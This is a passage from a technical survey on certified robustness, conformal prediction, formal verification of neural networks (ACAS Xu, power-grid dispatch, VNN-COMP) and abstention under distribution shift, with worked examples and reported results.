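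Their largest networks have about 2 billion parameters. Certified accuracy at a radius is the share of test images that the classifier gets right with a certificate for at least that radius. On ImageNet, a version for small changes had a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The best earlier model in the comparison reached 37.6% without artificially generated training images and 40.7% with them. At a radius of 1, a separate version reached 22.4%, up from 14.2%.

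Earlier Lipschitz-based methods soon stopped improving as networks grew, but quadrupling the width of LipNeXt raised its certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0% on a subset of 400 ImageNet classes. On CIFAR-10, however, a larger version classified more of the unaltered images correctly but had lower certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255, until Hu and colleagues added generated images to the training data.

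*LiST* argues that fixing the Lipschitz constant at 1 often prevents a network from producing large enough gaps between scores. The scale of the scores alone cannot explain this, because multiplying every score by ten also multiplies the constant by ten and leaves the radius unchanged. But the usual training loss depends on that scale, so the choice of constant affects what the network learns.

### Randomised smoothing

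Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network by certifying a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. Cohen and colleagues set it out as follows:

1. Take any classifier and choose a noise level $\sigma$.
2. Make many copies of the picture, and add independent normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every brightness value in each copy.
3. Classify every copy and answer with the most common class. This vote is a new classifier, called the smoothed classifier.
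4. From the counts, calculate a lower limit $p$ on the probability that a noisy copy gets the top class.
5. If $p$ is above 1/2, the certified radius is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Otherwise, give no certificate.

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose an attacker moves the picture by a vector $\delta$. The engineer knows only that the original classifier gives the top class to a share $p$ of noisy copies around the old position. Of all classifiers with this property, the one that loses the most votes after the move has a straight boundary at right angles to $\delta$. The noise in that direction is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, so the boundary must be at a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the original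 picture. After the move, the top class still has a probability of

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right),$$

which is above 1/2 until the picture reaches the boundary. In the example, a move of 0.5 can reduce the vote from 99% to 91%, and a move of 1 can reduce it to 63%. Every real classifier does at least as well as this worst case. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius is possible for someone who knows only the vote shares.

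Smoothing therefore gives the network something like the beam's gradual bending, because the vote can fall only at a limited rate as the input changes. It is also another form of Lipschitz margin, since applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to the vote probability gives a function whose Lipschitz constant is at most $1/\sigma$, whatever the network computes internally.

The number of copies limits the radius. With 10,000 copies and an allowed failure probability of 0.001, even a unanimous vote only shows that $p$ is at least 0.9993, so the radius cannot exceed about $3.2\sigma$. Using ten times as many copies raises this limit only to $3.8\sigma$. Increasing $\sigma$ also raises the limit, but the added noise hides more of the image.

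In *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), Sun, Mao and Vechev try to avoid this trade-off by choosing the noise level separately for each picture. A certificate is valid only if the noise level stays the same throughout the certified region, so they use a second smoothed model to choose it. The final radius is the smaller of the two models' radii, and the total failure probability is the sum of theirs.

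Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy pictures, so some smoothing methods first clean them with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise. The cleaned pictures differ from real ones, so the method itself creates a covariate shift. To address this shift, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, search for noise that leads to especially damaging errors after cleaning and train the classifier on the resulting pictures.

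The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent, at several radii:

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49 | 37 | 19 | 12 |
| Earlier denoising model, $\sigma = 0.5$ (tested by Sun and colleagues) | 64.4 | 52.4 | 0 | – |
| The same model, $\sigma = 1.0$ | 47.8 | 37.4 | 24.0 | – |
| Sun and colleagues, noise level chosen for each picture | 60.6 | 48.0 | 17.0 | – |
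| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74 | 64 | 40 | 29 |
| Hu and colleagues, without smoothing | – | 22.4 | – | – |

The zero in the second row follows from the ceiling of $3.2\sigma$, which is 1.6 at that noise level. At every radius shown, one of the two fixed noise levels did better than choosing the level for each picture. The advantage of Sun and colleagues' method is that one system gives reasonable results across the range, and it also beat the previous method of this kind at radii up to 1.5. Hedayatnia and colleagues reported the highest numbers, but they tested only 100 images, so each figure has a standard error of four to five points. Their row also combines classifiers with different noise levels.

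Hu and colleagues object that smoothing can certify a picture wrongly, typically with a probability below 0.1%, which they consider unacceptable for security-critical systems. That risk matters little when more than a third of the pictures have no certificate at a radius of 1. Computing time is a more serious obstacle. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet pictures with up to 100,000 copies each takes over 1,500 GPU-hours, or nearly two minutes per picture. Sun and colleagues needed 14 seconds for a small CIFAR-10 picture with 10,000 copies and standard smoothing, and 23 seconds with their own method. Certification at these speeds is too slow for an aircraft camera, although a simple vote needs far fewer copies.

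### How far a certified radius reaches

A radius of 1 allows a change of 255 brightness steps in one value, or of 25 steps in each of 100 values, or of 8 steps in each of 1,000, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Changes to the whole picture are another matter. Brightening every value in a 224 × 224 colour picture by 0.1 moves it by

$$0.1 \times \sqrt{224\times224\times3} \approx 38.8,$$

which is 33 times the radius of 1.16. To stay inside that radius, the change in every value would have to be below 0.003, less than a single step on the 255-step scale. A cloud passing over the runway can therefore take the picture far outside the certificate. The classifier may still answer correctly, and probably will if it learned from pictures in different light, but the certificate gives no guarantee of it.

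High resolution is not in itself a problem for Euclidean distance. Increasing a picture's resolution from 56 × 56 to 224 × 224 pixels makes the same change in brightness four times as large by this measure. But the larger picture can tolerate about four times as much noise, because averaging each 4 × 4 block of pixels makes independent noise four times smaller. Cohen and colleagues also observe that higher-resolution pictures can tolerate more noise.

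The results are worse when every pixel may change by up to some limit. The $p$-norm $(\sum_i|\delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$ is the Euclidean distance when $p=2$, and approaches the largest change in any single value as $p$ grows. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for $p$ above 2 and a broad class of noise that is independent from one value to the next, the largest radius smoothing can certify falls at least as fast as $1/d^{1/2-1/p}$, where $d$ is the number of input values. For a limit on each pixel, this approaches $1/\sqrt d$. With normal noise, a Euclidean radius of 1.16 covers changes of up to 0.021 in every value of a 32 × 32 colour picture, but only 0.003 at 224 × 224.

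Other kinds of noise do not solve the problem. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for a fixed radius and a fixed gap between the top two classes, any noise distribution that certifies $\ell_p$ robustness ($p > 2$) for every classifier must have a variance of at least order $d^{1-2/p}$ in 99% of the $d$ pixels. In large enough images, the noise overwhelms the content. The theorem does not rule out methods that use knowledge of a particular network.

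*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes a 2021 bound that seems to extend the problem to Euclidean distance. For any continuous noise distribution symmetric about zero, the certified radius is less than $5/\sqrt d$ times the size of a ball that contains slightly more than a share $p$ of the noise. But for normal noise with a fixed $\sigma$, the size of that ball grows almost in proportion to $\sqrt d$. For a 224 × 224 colour picture and $p = 0.99$, the bound is about $5\sigma$, more than twice the radius that smoothing actually certifies. The factor of $1/\sqrt d$ therefore reduces the radius only if the total amount of noise cannot grow with the picture.

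Certified accuracy gives an upper bound on risk. If every picture in deployment is a picture from $P$ moved by less than 1, with the same right answer, then a certified accuracy of 64% means an error rate of at most 36%. With a test set of only 100 pictures, the simple test-set formula raises this bound to 48% at 95% confidence. (Wasserstein certificates instead limit the average distance that inputs move.) The assumption that the right answer stays the same is essential, because a certificate only shows that the network's decision stays the same. If the network mistakes left for right in a night picture by a wide margin, that mistake also gets a large certified radius.

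### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a margin to the output. In place of a single estimate of the plane's offset, the system gives an interval that should contain the true offset in, say, 90% of cases. The method works with any trained network:

1. Set aside 999 labelled pictures from $P$ that played no part in training.
2. Calculate the size of the network's error on each, and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
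3. Let $q$ be the 900th error. In general, with $n$ pictures and a target coverage $c$, take the error at position $(n+1)c$, rounded up.
4. For each new picture, report the estimate plus or minus $q$.

If $q$ is 0.8 m and the network estimates that the plane is 2.1 m left of the line, the interval runs from 1.3 m to 2.9 m left. The guarantee follows from counting ranks. If the new picture comes from the same source as the other 999, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so it is among the 900 smallest with a probability of 90%, or slightly more if there are ties. This requires no assumption about the network or the shape of $P$, although a less accurate network produces wider intervals.

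The 90% is an average over all pictures and over the choice of calibration pictures. If 80% of pictures come from the morning and the interval contains the plane's position for all of them, it could contain the position for only 50% of the rest. The guarantee also places no limit on the error in the remaining 10% of cases, where the plane might be 1 m or 20 m outside the interval.

After a shift, the new picture no longer comes from the same source and the counting argument fails. How much coverage can fall depends on the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. "The interval contains the true offset" is an event, so

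$$\text{coverage under } Q \ge c - \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

At a distance of 0.05, coverage can fall from 90% to 85% if the shift moves 5% of the probability from cases the intervals cover to cases they miss.

The earlier shadow example comes close to this worst case. Shadows appeared in 1% of the test pictures and 40% of the pictures in use, a total variation distance of 0.39, so the guaranteed coverage is 51%. If the network's largest errors are all on pictures with shadows, intervals with 90% coverage under $P$ contain the true offset in none of the pictures with shadows and about 91% of the others. Coverage in use then falls to 54.5%. If an airline adds night flights, whose pictures are unlike any in the calibration set, and a fifth of the pictures in use come from them, the guaranteed coverage falls to 70%. If all of the pictures do, it falls to zero.

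An engineer who can put an upper limit on the distance can compensate in advance. To keep 90% coverage at distances up to 0.05, the engineer calibrates for 95%, using the 950th error instead of the 900th. This method needs no information about which inputs become more common or whether the right answers change, but it does need the upper limit, which unlabelled pictures can't supply because they give only a lower bound on the distance. Even a limit of 0.10 requires intervals that contain the true offset in every case under $P$, and above that the method can give only the full range of possible offsets.

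Another way to limit the shift is to assume that no case becomes more than ten times as likely. The rate of misses can then rise at most tenfold, so calibrating for 99% coverage keeps coverage at or above 90%. This holds even though the total variation distance could be as large as 0.9.

If the engineer knows how the mix of inputs has changed, and the right answer for each input has not, a weighted version can give narrower intervals. Each calibration error receives the weight

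$$w(x) = \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)},$$

and the new picture also receives its weight, as if its error were infinite. The interval's half-width is then the smallest error at which the accumulated weight reaches 90% of the total. With weights that are exactly right, coverage under $Q$ is at least 90%.

In the shadow example, a picture with a shadow has a weight of $0.40/0.01 = 40$ and any other picture has a weight of about 0.6. Suppose 10 of the 999 calibration pictures have shadows, and these have the ten largest errors. The other 989 pictures then account for only about 60% of the total weight, so the interval must also be wide enough to cover most of the shadow pictures. If the new picture has a shadow, the half-width is the ninth-smallest of those ten errors. The width therefore depends heavily on a few pictures. The 999 weighted pictures are equivalent to about 61 unweighted ones by the usual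 formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$.

Wrong weights can reduce the guarantee by up to the total variation distance between $Q$ and the distribution that the weights imply. No choice of weights can help with night pictures if the calibration set comes only from the morning, because $P(x)$ is zero for those pictures. Weights also can't correct for a concept shift, such as the remounted camera.

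If the true offset becomes known soon after each estimate, perhaps from a precise positioning system, the engineer can adjust the intervals during use. For example, each miss could widen the half-width by 9 cm and each success could narrow it by 1 cm. As long as errors never exceed 20 m, the share of misses over 10,000 pictures is then within about 2 percentage points of 10%, however the conditions change, because a much higher share would have widened the half-width past 20 m and misses would have stopped. This guarantee covers only the long-run average. When the first night flight begins, the half-width is still suited to the morning, and dozens of estimates in a row could miss before the interval is wide enough.

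## Proving limits over a declared input domain

An engineer who can specify the full range of inputs a system might receive can aim for a stronger guarantee than a conformal interval. Network verification attempts to prove that no input in a given range makes a trained network break a specification, or to find an input that does. A proof holds for every input in the range, however rare, whatever the deployment distribution. The earlier calculation of a generator's highest setting was a small example of verification. It took one line because the network had a single ReLU unit, but useful networks have hundreds or more.

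### Two networks small enough to check by hand

Suppose a network computes

$$f(x) = \max(0,\,x+1) - \max(0,\,x)$$

for inputs from −1 to 1, and the specification is that the output stays between 0 and 1. The cheapest method, interval arithmetic, works out a range for each operation in turn:

1. $x+1$ lies between 0 and 2, and so does the output of the first unit.
2. $x$ lies between −1 and 1, so the output of the second unit lies between 0 and 1.
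3. The difference lies between $0-1=-1$ and $2-0=2$.

The range [−1, 2] is sound but too wide to prove the specification. An output of −1 would require $x$ to be −1 in the first unit and 1 in the second at the same time.

We get the exact range by splitting the input range at 0, where the second unit switches on, and keeping the formulas in terms of $x$. From −1 to 0, the second unit outputs 0 and $f(x) = x+1$, which runs from 0 to 1. From 0 to 1, both units are on and $f(x) = (x+1) - x = 1$. The true range is therefore [0, 1], and the specification holds. Splitting alone is not enough, because interval arithmetic on the right half still gives [0, 2].

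Bound propagation keeps the formulas but does not split. It encloses each unit between two straight lines. Between −1 and 1, $\max(0,x)$ is never above the line $(x+1)/2$ and never below $\alpha x$, for any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. The first unit is always on, so

$$\frac{x+1}{2} \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; 1 + (1-\alpha)x.$$

The lower limit never falls below 0. The upper limit reaches 2 if $\alpha=0$ but only 1 if $\alpha=1$, so a program that searches for the best slope proves the specification without splitting.

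Straight-line limits are sometimes too loose to prove a specification. The network $g(x) = \max(0,x) - 2\max(0,\,x-0.5)$ peaks at 0.5 when $x=0.5$ and then falls back to 0. Over the same input range, the best upper limit from lines of this kind is 0.75. If the specification is that the output never exceeds 0.6, bound propagation returns "unknown", because the limit is too high for a proof and no input breaks the specification. Branch and bound then divides the problem at $x=0$. Below 0, both units are off and the output is 0. Above 0, the first unit is on, and the lines give a limit of exactly 0.5. In a larger network, the program keeps dividing any part that is still "unknown" until it has a proof for every part or finds an input that breaks the specification.

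An exact solver can also take in the whole network as one optimisation problem, called a mixed-integer program, with a yes-or-no variable $b$ for each unit. For $y = \max(0,x)$ with $x$ between −1 and 1, the constraints are

$$y \ge 0,\quad y \ge x,\quad y \le b,\quad y \le x + 1 - b,\quad b \in \{0,1\}.$$

Setting $b=0$ forces $y=0$, and setting $b=1$ forces $y=x$. The solver looks for the largest output over all inputs and all settings of the yes-or-no variables. If $b$ could also take values between 0 and 1, the constraints would allow any $y$ up to $(x+1)/2$, which is the upper line from bound propagation. Solvers use this looser version to rule out many settings without trying each one.

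### Why exact answers are expensive

A network with $n$ ReLU units has up to $2^n$ combinations of units that are on and off, or about $2\times10^{90}$ for 300 units. A clever program can skip most of them, but probably not always. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) points out that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

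Turning a logic puzzle into a network shows the difficulty. The puzzle is to determine whether any assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause has a form such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true".

1. Let each statement be an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false.
2. For the clause above, compute $\max(0,\, b - a - c)$. This is 1 if A and C are false and B is true, which breaks the clause, and 0 for every other assignment.
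3. For each input $a$, compute $a - \max(0,\, 2a-1)$. This is 0 if $a$ is 0 or 1 and positive in between.
4. Add all these terms together to get the output.

The output is never negative, and it is 0 exactly when the inputs solve the puzzle. Proving that the output is always above 0 therefore means proving that the puzzle has no solution. A fast verifier for all networks would solve every such puzzle quickly, and researchers have found no method that does so after decades of work.

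Finding a counterexample can take as long as proving that none exists, but anyone can easily check one by running the network on it. A proof may be enormous. Organisers of the annual competition for verification tools check counterexamples by running the network, but they generally have no direct way to check proofs. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) name checkable proofs as a longer-term goal in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. One of that year's benchmarks contains pairs of networks that compute the same function, where the second is deliberately harder to verify. How hard a network is to verify therefore depends on how it is built as well as on what it computes.

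### Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

ACAS Xu is a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. An early version looked up its advice in a 2 GB table. Researchers trained 45 networks, which take up less than 3 MB in total, to replace the table. Each network has 300 hidden units and five inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same height determine which network the system uses. That network scores five options: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and a weak or strong turn to either side.

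Earlier certification work had tested the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a test of any size leaves some inputs unchecked. Katz and colleagues therefore wrote Reluplex, which extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Reluplex searches for an input that breaks a property. It lets a unit's output differ temporarily from $\max(0,x)$ and repairs these differences one at a time. If it has to repair the same unit five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off. The search ends when it finds a genuine counterexample or when every case leads to a contradiction, which proves that the property holds.

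| Property | Proved | Broken | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold (low scores are good) | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| Consistent advice in a specific region (six properties, one network each) | 4 | 1 | 1 |

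The numbers are counts of property-network pairs. Of the 171 pairs, Reluplex proved the property for 130, found counterexamples for 36 and ran out of time on 5. The 41 proofs in the first row took about 110 hours. Even so, Reluplex needed far fewer splits than in the worst case, because splitting on about a tenth of the units often settled the rest.

Most of the failures were faults in the specification. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so a network used after a turn advisory may rate "clear of conflict" worst even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable. The broken property in the last row was a real defect. With a large vertical separation and a previous advisory of "weak left", the network should have advised "weak left" again or "clear of conflict", but for some inputs it did neither.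 Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy with the lookup table, and retraining was to fix it.

Wider input ranges also take much longer to check. Katz and colleagues checked whether one network's advice stayed the same when every input moved by up to a given amount from a chosen starting point. For one starting point, the proof took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

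Each of these properties covers a single piece of advice, but the system gives a series of them during an encounter, and every turn changes the inputs that the next network receives. Suppose the intruder is directly ahead and the system advises a strong left turn, then a strong right turn, then left again. The system never advises "clear of conflict", so it satisfies the properties in the third row throughout, but the aircraft flies almost straight at the intruder. A proof of safety would have to cover the whole sequence and make assumptions about how quickly the aircraft responds and what the intruder does.

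One way to build such a proof is to start with a range of possible positions, find all the advice that the networks could give within it, calculate the range of positions that could follow, and repeat. Overestimates tend to accumulate. If each step makes the range 5% wider than necessary and the excess compounds, the range is almost 19 times as wide as necessary after 60 steps. Katz and colleagues suggested combining Reluplex with an existing analysis of the regions from which no collision can occur, but they left this for future work. Researchers now hold a separate competition for closed-loop systems like this one, where the network's output affects its later inputs. In the competition's 2026 report, Sasaki and co-authors contrast its problems with the open-loop ones in the main verification competition.

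### Power-grid dispatch

Grid operators have to decide how much each generator should produce. The optimal power flow problem is to find the cheapest outputs that meet demand without exceeding the limits of any generator or line. Conventional solvers are slow when operators need thousands of answers. A trained network can be hundreds or thousands of times faster, but its answers may overload a line.

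Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, calculated how large the violations could be. They used the DC version of the problem, which approximates an ordinary alternating-current grid with linear equations. Their test grids had between 9 and 300 buses (the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect). Each customer's demand could vary separately from 60% to 100% of its maximum. For each grid they solved 100,000 examples, trained networks with 150 hidden units on most of them, and used a mixed-integer program to find the worst violation over the whole range. The table compares this with the worst violation among the 100,000 examples, in megawatts, for four of the seven grids:

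| Grid | Generators: worst sampled | Generators: worst proved | Lines: worst sampled | Lines: worst proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 buses | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 57 buses | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 118 buses | 149.4 | 997.8 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 300 buses | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

Across all the grids, the proved worst case was on average 6.7 times the sampled one. Venzke and colleagues describe the difference as up to one order of magnitude, but for the lines of the 118-bus grid it was a factor of 32.7. The networks' average error, which was below 1%, did not indicate this gap. For the 57-bus grid, however, the method proved that no demand in the range could overload a line. The method took about five minutes per network on a laptop.

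Sampling misses these cases because the worst demands lie at the edges of the input range. The 118-bus grid has 99 separate demands. Suppose a bad violation occurs only if ten particular demands each fall in a specified tenth of their range, either the top or the bottom. If the demands are sampled independently and uniformly, one sample in ten billion meets this condition, and 100,000 samples will almost certainly include none.

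The solver also returns the demands that cause the worst violation, so an engineer can run the network on them and confirm that the violation is real. The engineer can be less sure that nothing worse exists. To save time, Venzke and colleagues treated 57% of the units, on average, as permanently on or off because those units had never switched in any of the examples. If one of them switches for some demand outside the examples, the true worst violation could be larger than the proved one.

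Venzke and colleagues also bounded the distance between the network's answer and the best one. Measuring this distance requires the best answer, which is the solution of a known optimisation problem, so they could add the conditions for that solution to the mixed-integer program. In the worst case on the 118-bus grid, the network's setting for a generator differed from the best setting by 266% of the generator's operating range. The extra conditions made the program much harder to solve, and the solver could not finish within three hours for the two largest grids.

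### Reducing the worst case through training

If the worst cases lie at the edges, an engineer could train a network on a wider range than it will use. Venzke and colleagues tested this idea by taking networks they had trained on demands from 60% to 100% and verifying them on narrower ranges. Narrowing the range can never raise the maximum, but the worst cases shrank proportionally more than the range did. For the three grids they examined, narrowing the range by 40%, to between 68% and 92%, reduced every worst case by more than 80%.

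The networks were not retrained on a wider range of demand, and doing so could be difficult in this application. Above 100% of maximum demand, the optimal power flow problem often has no solution, which leaves no correct output for the network to learn.

In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) used bound propagation in each round of training to calculate an upper limit on the violations over the whole input range, and added that limit to the training loss. They also moved to the full alternating-current equations, which multiply voltages by currents and are much harder to bound. They tested the method on grids with 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses.

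They compared two designs. The first predicts the generators' outputs and voltages, and an ordinary solver computes the rest of the grid. Bound propagation does not work through that solver, so it can check the generators' limits but not the lines'. The second design predicts the voltage at every bus. Fixed formulas then give all the currents and power flows, so every limit can be checked. The verifier can only prove or disprove a given limit, so they repeatedly halved the search range to find the lowest limit it could prove. If it ran out of time, they kept the last limit it had proved.

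The next table gives the proved limits on violations for the second design, with and without the training penalty. The values are per-unit, meaning multiples of a reference value for each quantity.

| Violation | 57 buses, ordinary | 57 buses, with penalty | 793 buses, ordinary | 793 buses, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active power of generators | 68.89 | 0.73 | 3,820 | 4.66 |
| Reactive power of generators | 63.06 | 3.90 | 3,559 | 6.72 |
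| Line flow | 10.96 | 0 | 38.33 | 2.12 |
| Voltage | 3.44 | 0.13 | 53.0 | 0.35 |

Active power does useful work, while reactive power flows back and forth and helps support the voltage. For the first design, the penalty lowered the limits on active power by 45% to 89%, and the limit on generator voltage for the 118-bus grid fell to zero.

Giraud and colleagues describe this as the first complete verification of all operating constraints for large networks of this type. "Verification" here means that they proved a limit on the size of every violation, so violations can still occur. A limit of 0.35 on voltage allows a bus to exceed its permitted voltage by 35% of the reference value. They acknowledge that this limit may have to be lowered before operators can use such networks. They consider excessive generator settings less serious than excessive line flows, because an operator can cut a generator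 back to its permitted maximum but cannot set a line flow directly.

The drop from 3,820 to 4.66 also overstates the improvement in the network's behaviour, because much of the larger number comes from loose bounds and a search that ran out of time. On the 793-bus test set, the worst violation of active power was 0.75 without the penalty and 0.76 with it, and the worst voltage violation rose from 0.01 to 0.05. In another experiment, Giraud and colleagues narrowed the input range towards a single pattern of demand. The limits for the first design fell almost to zero, but those for the second stayed large. The output can hardly vary over so narrow a range, so they attribute the second design's large limits mainly to loose bounds. The penalty clearly made the networks easier to bound, but its effect on the true worst case is uncertain.

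On the 793-bus grid, the penalty also reduced the average match between demand and supply at individual buses, from 89.5% to 84.9% for active power and from 81.7% to 72.0% for reactive power. The limits do not capture this decline, and the second design does not guarantee that each customer receives the right amount of power.

### What the tools can handle

Seven tools completed the 2025 verification competition, which had 16 regular sets of problems and 9 additional ones. α,β-CROWN won. It combines bound propagation, a search for the best slopes, and branch and bound, and runs largely on graphics processors. In the regular sets, it solved 2,575 problems, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in 1,082. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the best tools are converging on this combination of methods. The competition still includes the ACAS Xu networks, but tools now get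 less than two minutes for each property, whereas the original proofs took from seconds to days.

The number of parameters, the adjustable values in a network, is a poor guide to how hard the network is to verify. The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of its problems allowed only one pixel to change. Several others had tens of millions of parameters but only a handful of inputs. The two vision transformers, which use attention, had fewer than 80,000 parameters and only two or three layers, and their problems allowed each brightness value to change by at most 1/255. The organisers also included problems they expected to be hard, so a problem's inclusion does not mean that any tool solved it.

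Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, announced the next competition for 24 and 25 July 2026 in Lisbon.

### Inputs with no usable range

ACAS Xu and the power-grid networks suit verification because their inputs are physical quantities with known limits. A minimum and maximum for each input describe the declared domain fairly well. The proof does not cover inputs outside that domain, but a simple check during use can detect when a speed or a demand is out of range.

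The natural domain for a car's camera is "all real street scenes", but nobody can write this down as limits on pixels. If every pixel may take any value, almost every picture in the domain is meaningless noise, and the network will fail any strict requirement on some of these pictures. Narrowing the domain to street scenes would require a formula that separates pictures of streets from all other pictures, and the specification "report every pedestrian" would require another that identifies which pictures contain a pedestrian. Developers train networks for this task because they cannot write such formulas. Checking the network on a large collection of photographs is only a test and does not prove how it behaves on other scenes. Proofs about whole AI systems would face this problem on a much larger scale.

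Researchers therefore verify narrower input domains. Most image problems in the competition allow small changes to the pixels of individual pictures, much like certified radii. Another set uses a detailed three-dimensional model of indoor rooms to check whether a classifier still recognises an object when the camera moves. This is closer to what happens to a real camera, but the movements are tiny, for example 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. Even these movements change many pixels at once, and the verifier has to account for every combination of the changes.

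A third approach uses another network to generate the images. One competition problem concerns a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images, much as TaxiNet does. A generator network produces the controller's camera images from the plane's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent other variation in the scene. The verifier treats the generator and controller as a single network with only four inputs, each with clear limits. As with a simulator, a proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, so if the generator never learned to draw the plane's own shadow, the proof does not cover images that contain it.

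### Proofs about exact arithmetic

Most verifiers prove facts about a network that uses exact arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds its results. In the common 64-bit format, adding 1 to $2^{53}$ gives $2^{53}$ again, because the format cannot represent $2^{53} + 1$. Calculating $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ from left to right therefore gives 0, but subtracting before adding 1 gives 1. The order of addition in a deployed network depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once, so the same network can give different outputs on different machines.

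Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that rounding in the deployed program can invalidate a verifier's bounds. Many verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, so their bounds contain the output that exact arithmetic would give. The deployed program's output may still lie outside those bounds if the program adds numbers in a different order.

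To test existing tools, Szász and colleagues altered a classifier of handwritten digits so that it behaved normally in some computing environments and gave wrong answers in others. In one case, accuracy was 98.11% when a graphics processor handled ten pictures at a time and 0.11% when it handled one at a time. They ran ten set-ups of well-known verifiers, including an earlier version of α,β-CROWN, on four altered networks. Two of the networks had hidden behaviour that no set-up detected. One of these gave no wrong answers of the hidden kind in any environment the researchers tried, although it could in principle, while the other gave them after only a change of numerical precision.

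This attack requires tampering with the network, so it matters most when a company verifies a network from an outside supplier. In an honestly trained network, rounding usually changes the output very little, but in a close case it can decide whether the output meets the specification. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a specification on one machine but not on another. When they also accepted counterexamples that missed by no more than a millionth, the number of wrong or unsupported results rose from 2 to 20 for one tool and from 0 to 19 for another.

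Szász and colleagues suggest possible directions for a repair but do not offer one. If the deployed program always uses the same precision and order of addition, a verifier can follow exactly the same steps, so its bounds hold for that program. This requires the engineer to know every relevant detail of the hardware and software, and the proof no longer holds if any of them changes. Another possibility is integer arithmetic, in which the rounding error has a fixed limit.

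A verifier could also allow for every order at once. A standard result in numerical analysis limits the rounding error of a weighted sum with $n$ terms to about

$$n\,u \sum_i |w_i x_i|,$$

whatever the order of addition, where $u$ is about $6\times10^{-8}$ for the 32-bit numbers that many networks use. With 1,000 terms whose sizes add up to 50, the error is at most 0.003. If the verifier widens every sum by this amount, a network that depends on large rounding errors will fail to get a proof instead of getting a false one. In 2026, Murray took up the same gap between exact and deployed arithmetic for certified radii based on Lipschitz constants. Allowances of this kind grow from layer to layer, so a deep network may need to satisfy its specification by a wide margin before a verifier can prove anything about the program that actually runs.

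## Declining to answer on unfamiliar inputs

A system can limit the damage from unfamiliar inputs by abstaining, which means declining to give an output. This is useful when proofs and safety margins don't help, such as when a network trained on morning pictures receives one taken after dark. When the system abstains, a human or a simpler controller has to take over, which has its own drawbacks.

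### The price of a refusal

Let $S$ be the set of inputs that the system answers, and let each refusal cost $c$. The total loss under $Q$ is the loss on answered inputs plus the cost of the refusals:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(f(x),y)\,\mathbf{1}(x\in S)] + c\,\Pr_Q[x\notin S].$$

Suppose the simplified TaxiNet, which only decides between left and right, receives 8,000 morning pictures and 2,000 night pictures. It gets 80 of the morning pictures wrong. A wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a refusal has a loss of 0.2. The night answers are all correct in world A and all wrong in world B.

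| Policy | Wrong answers, A / B | Refusals | Average total loss, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 80 / 2,080 | 0 | 0.008 / 0.208 |
| Refuse night pictures | 80 / 80 | 2,000 | 0.048 / 0.048 |
| Refuse everything | 0 / 0 | 10,000 | 0.200 / 0.200 |

The last policy guarantees zero wrong answers under every possible distribution, but the network never steers the plane. The second policy has the same loss in both worlds because the loss from a refusal doesn't depend on the right answer. Abstention therefore avoids the two-worlds argument if the system can identify which pictures to refuse.

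A useful guarantee has to limit refusals as well as errors. It can limit refusals of ordinary inputs from $P$, but it cannot set a fixed limit on refusals under $Q$, because refusing every picture may be correct if they all come from a night flight.

### A guarantee for arbitrary inputs

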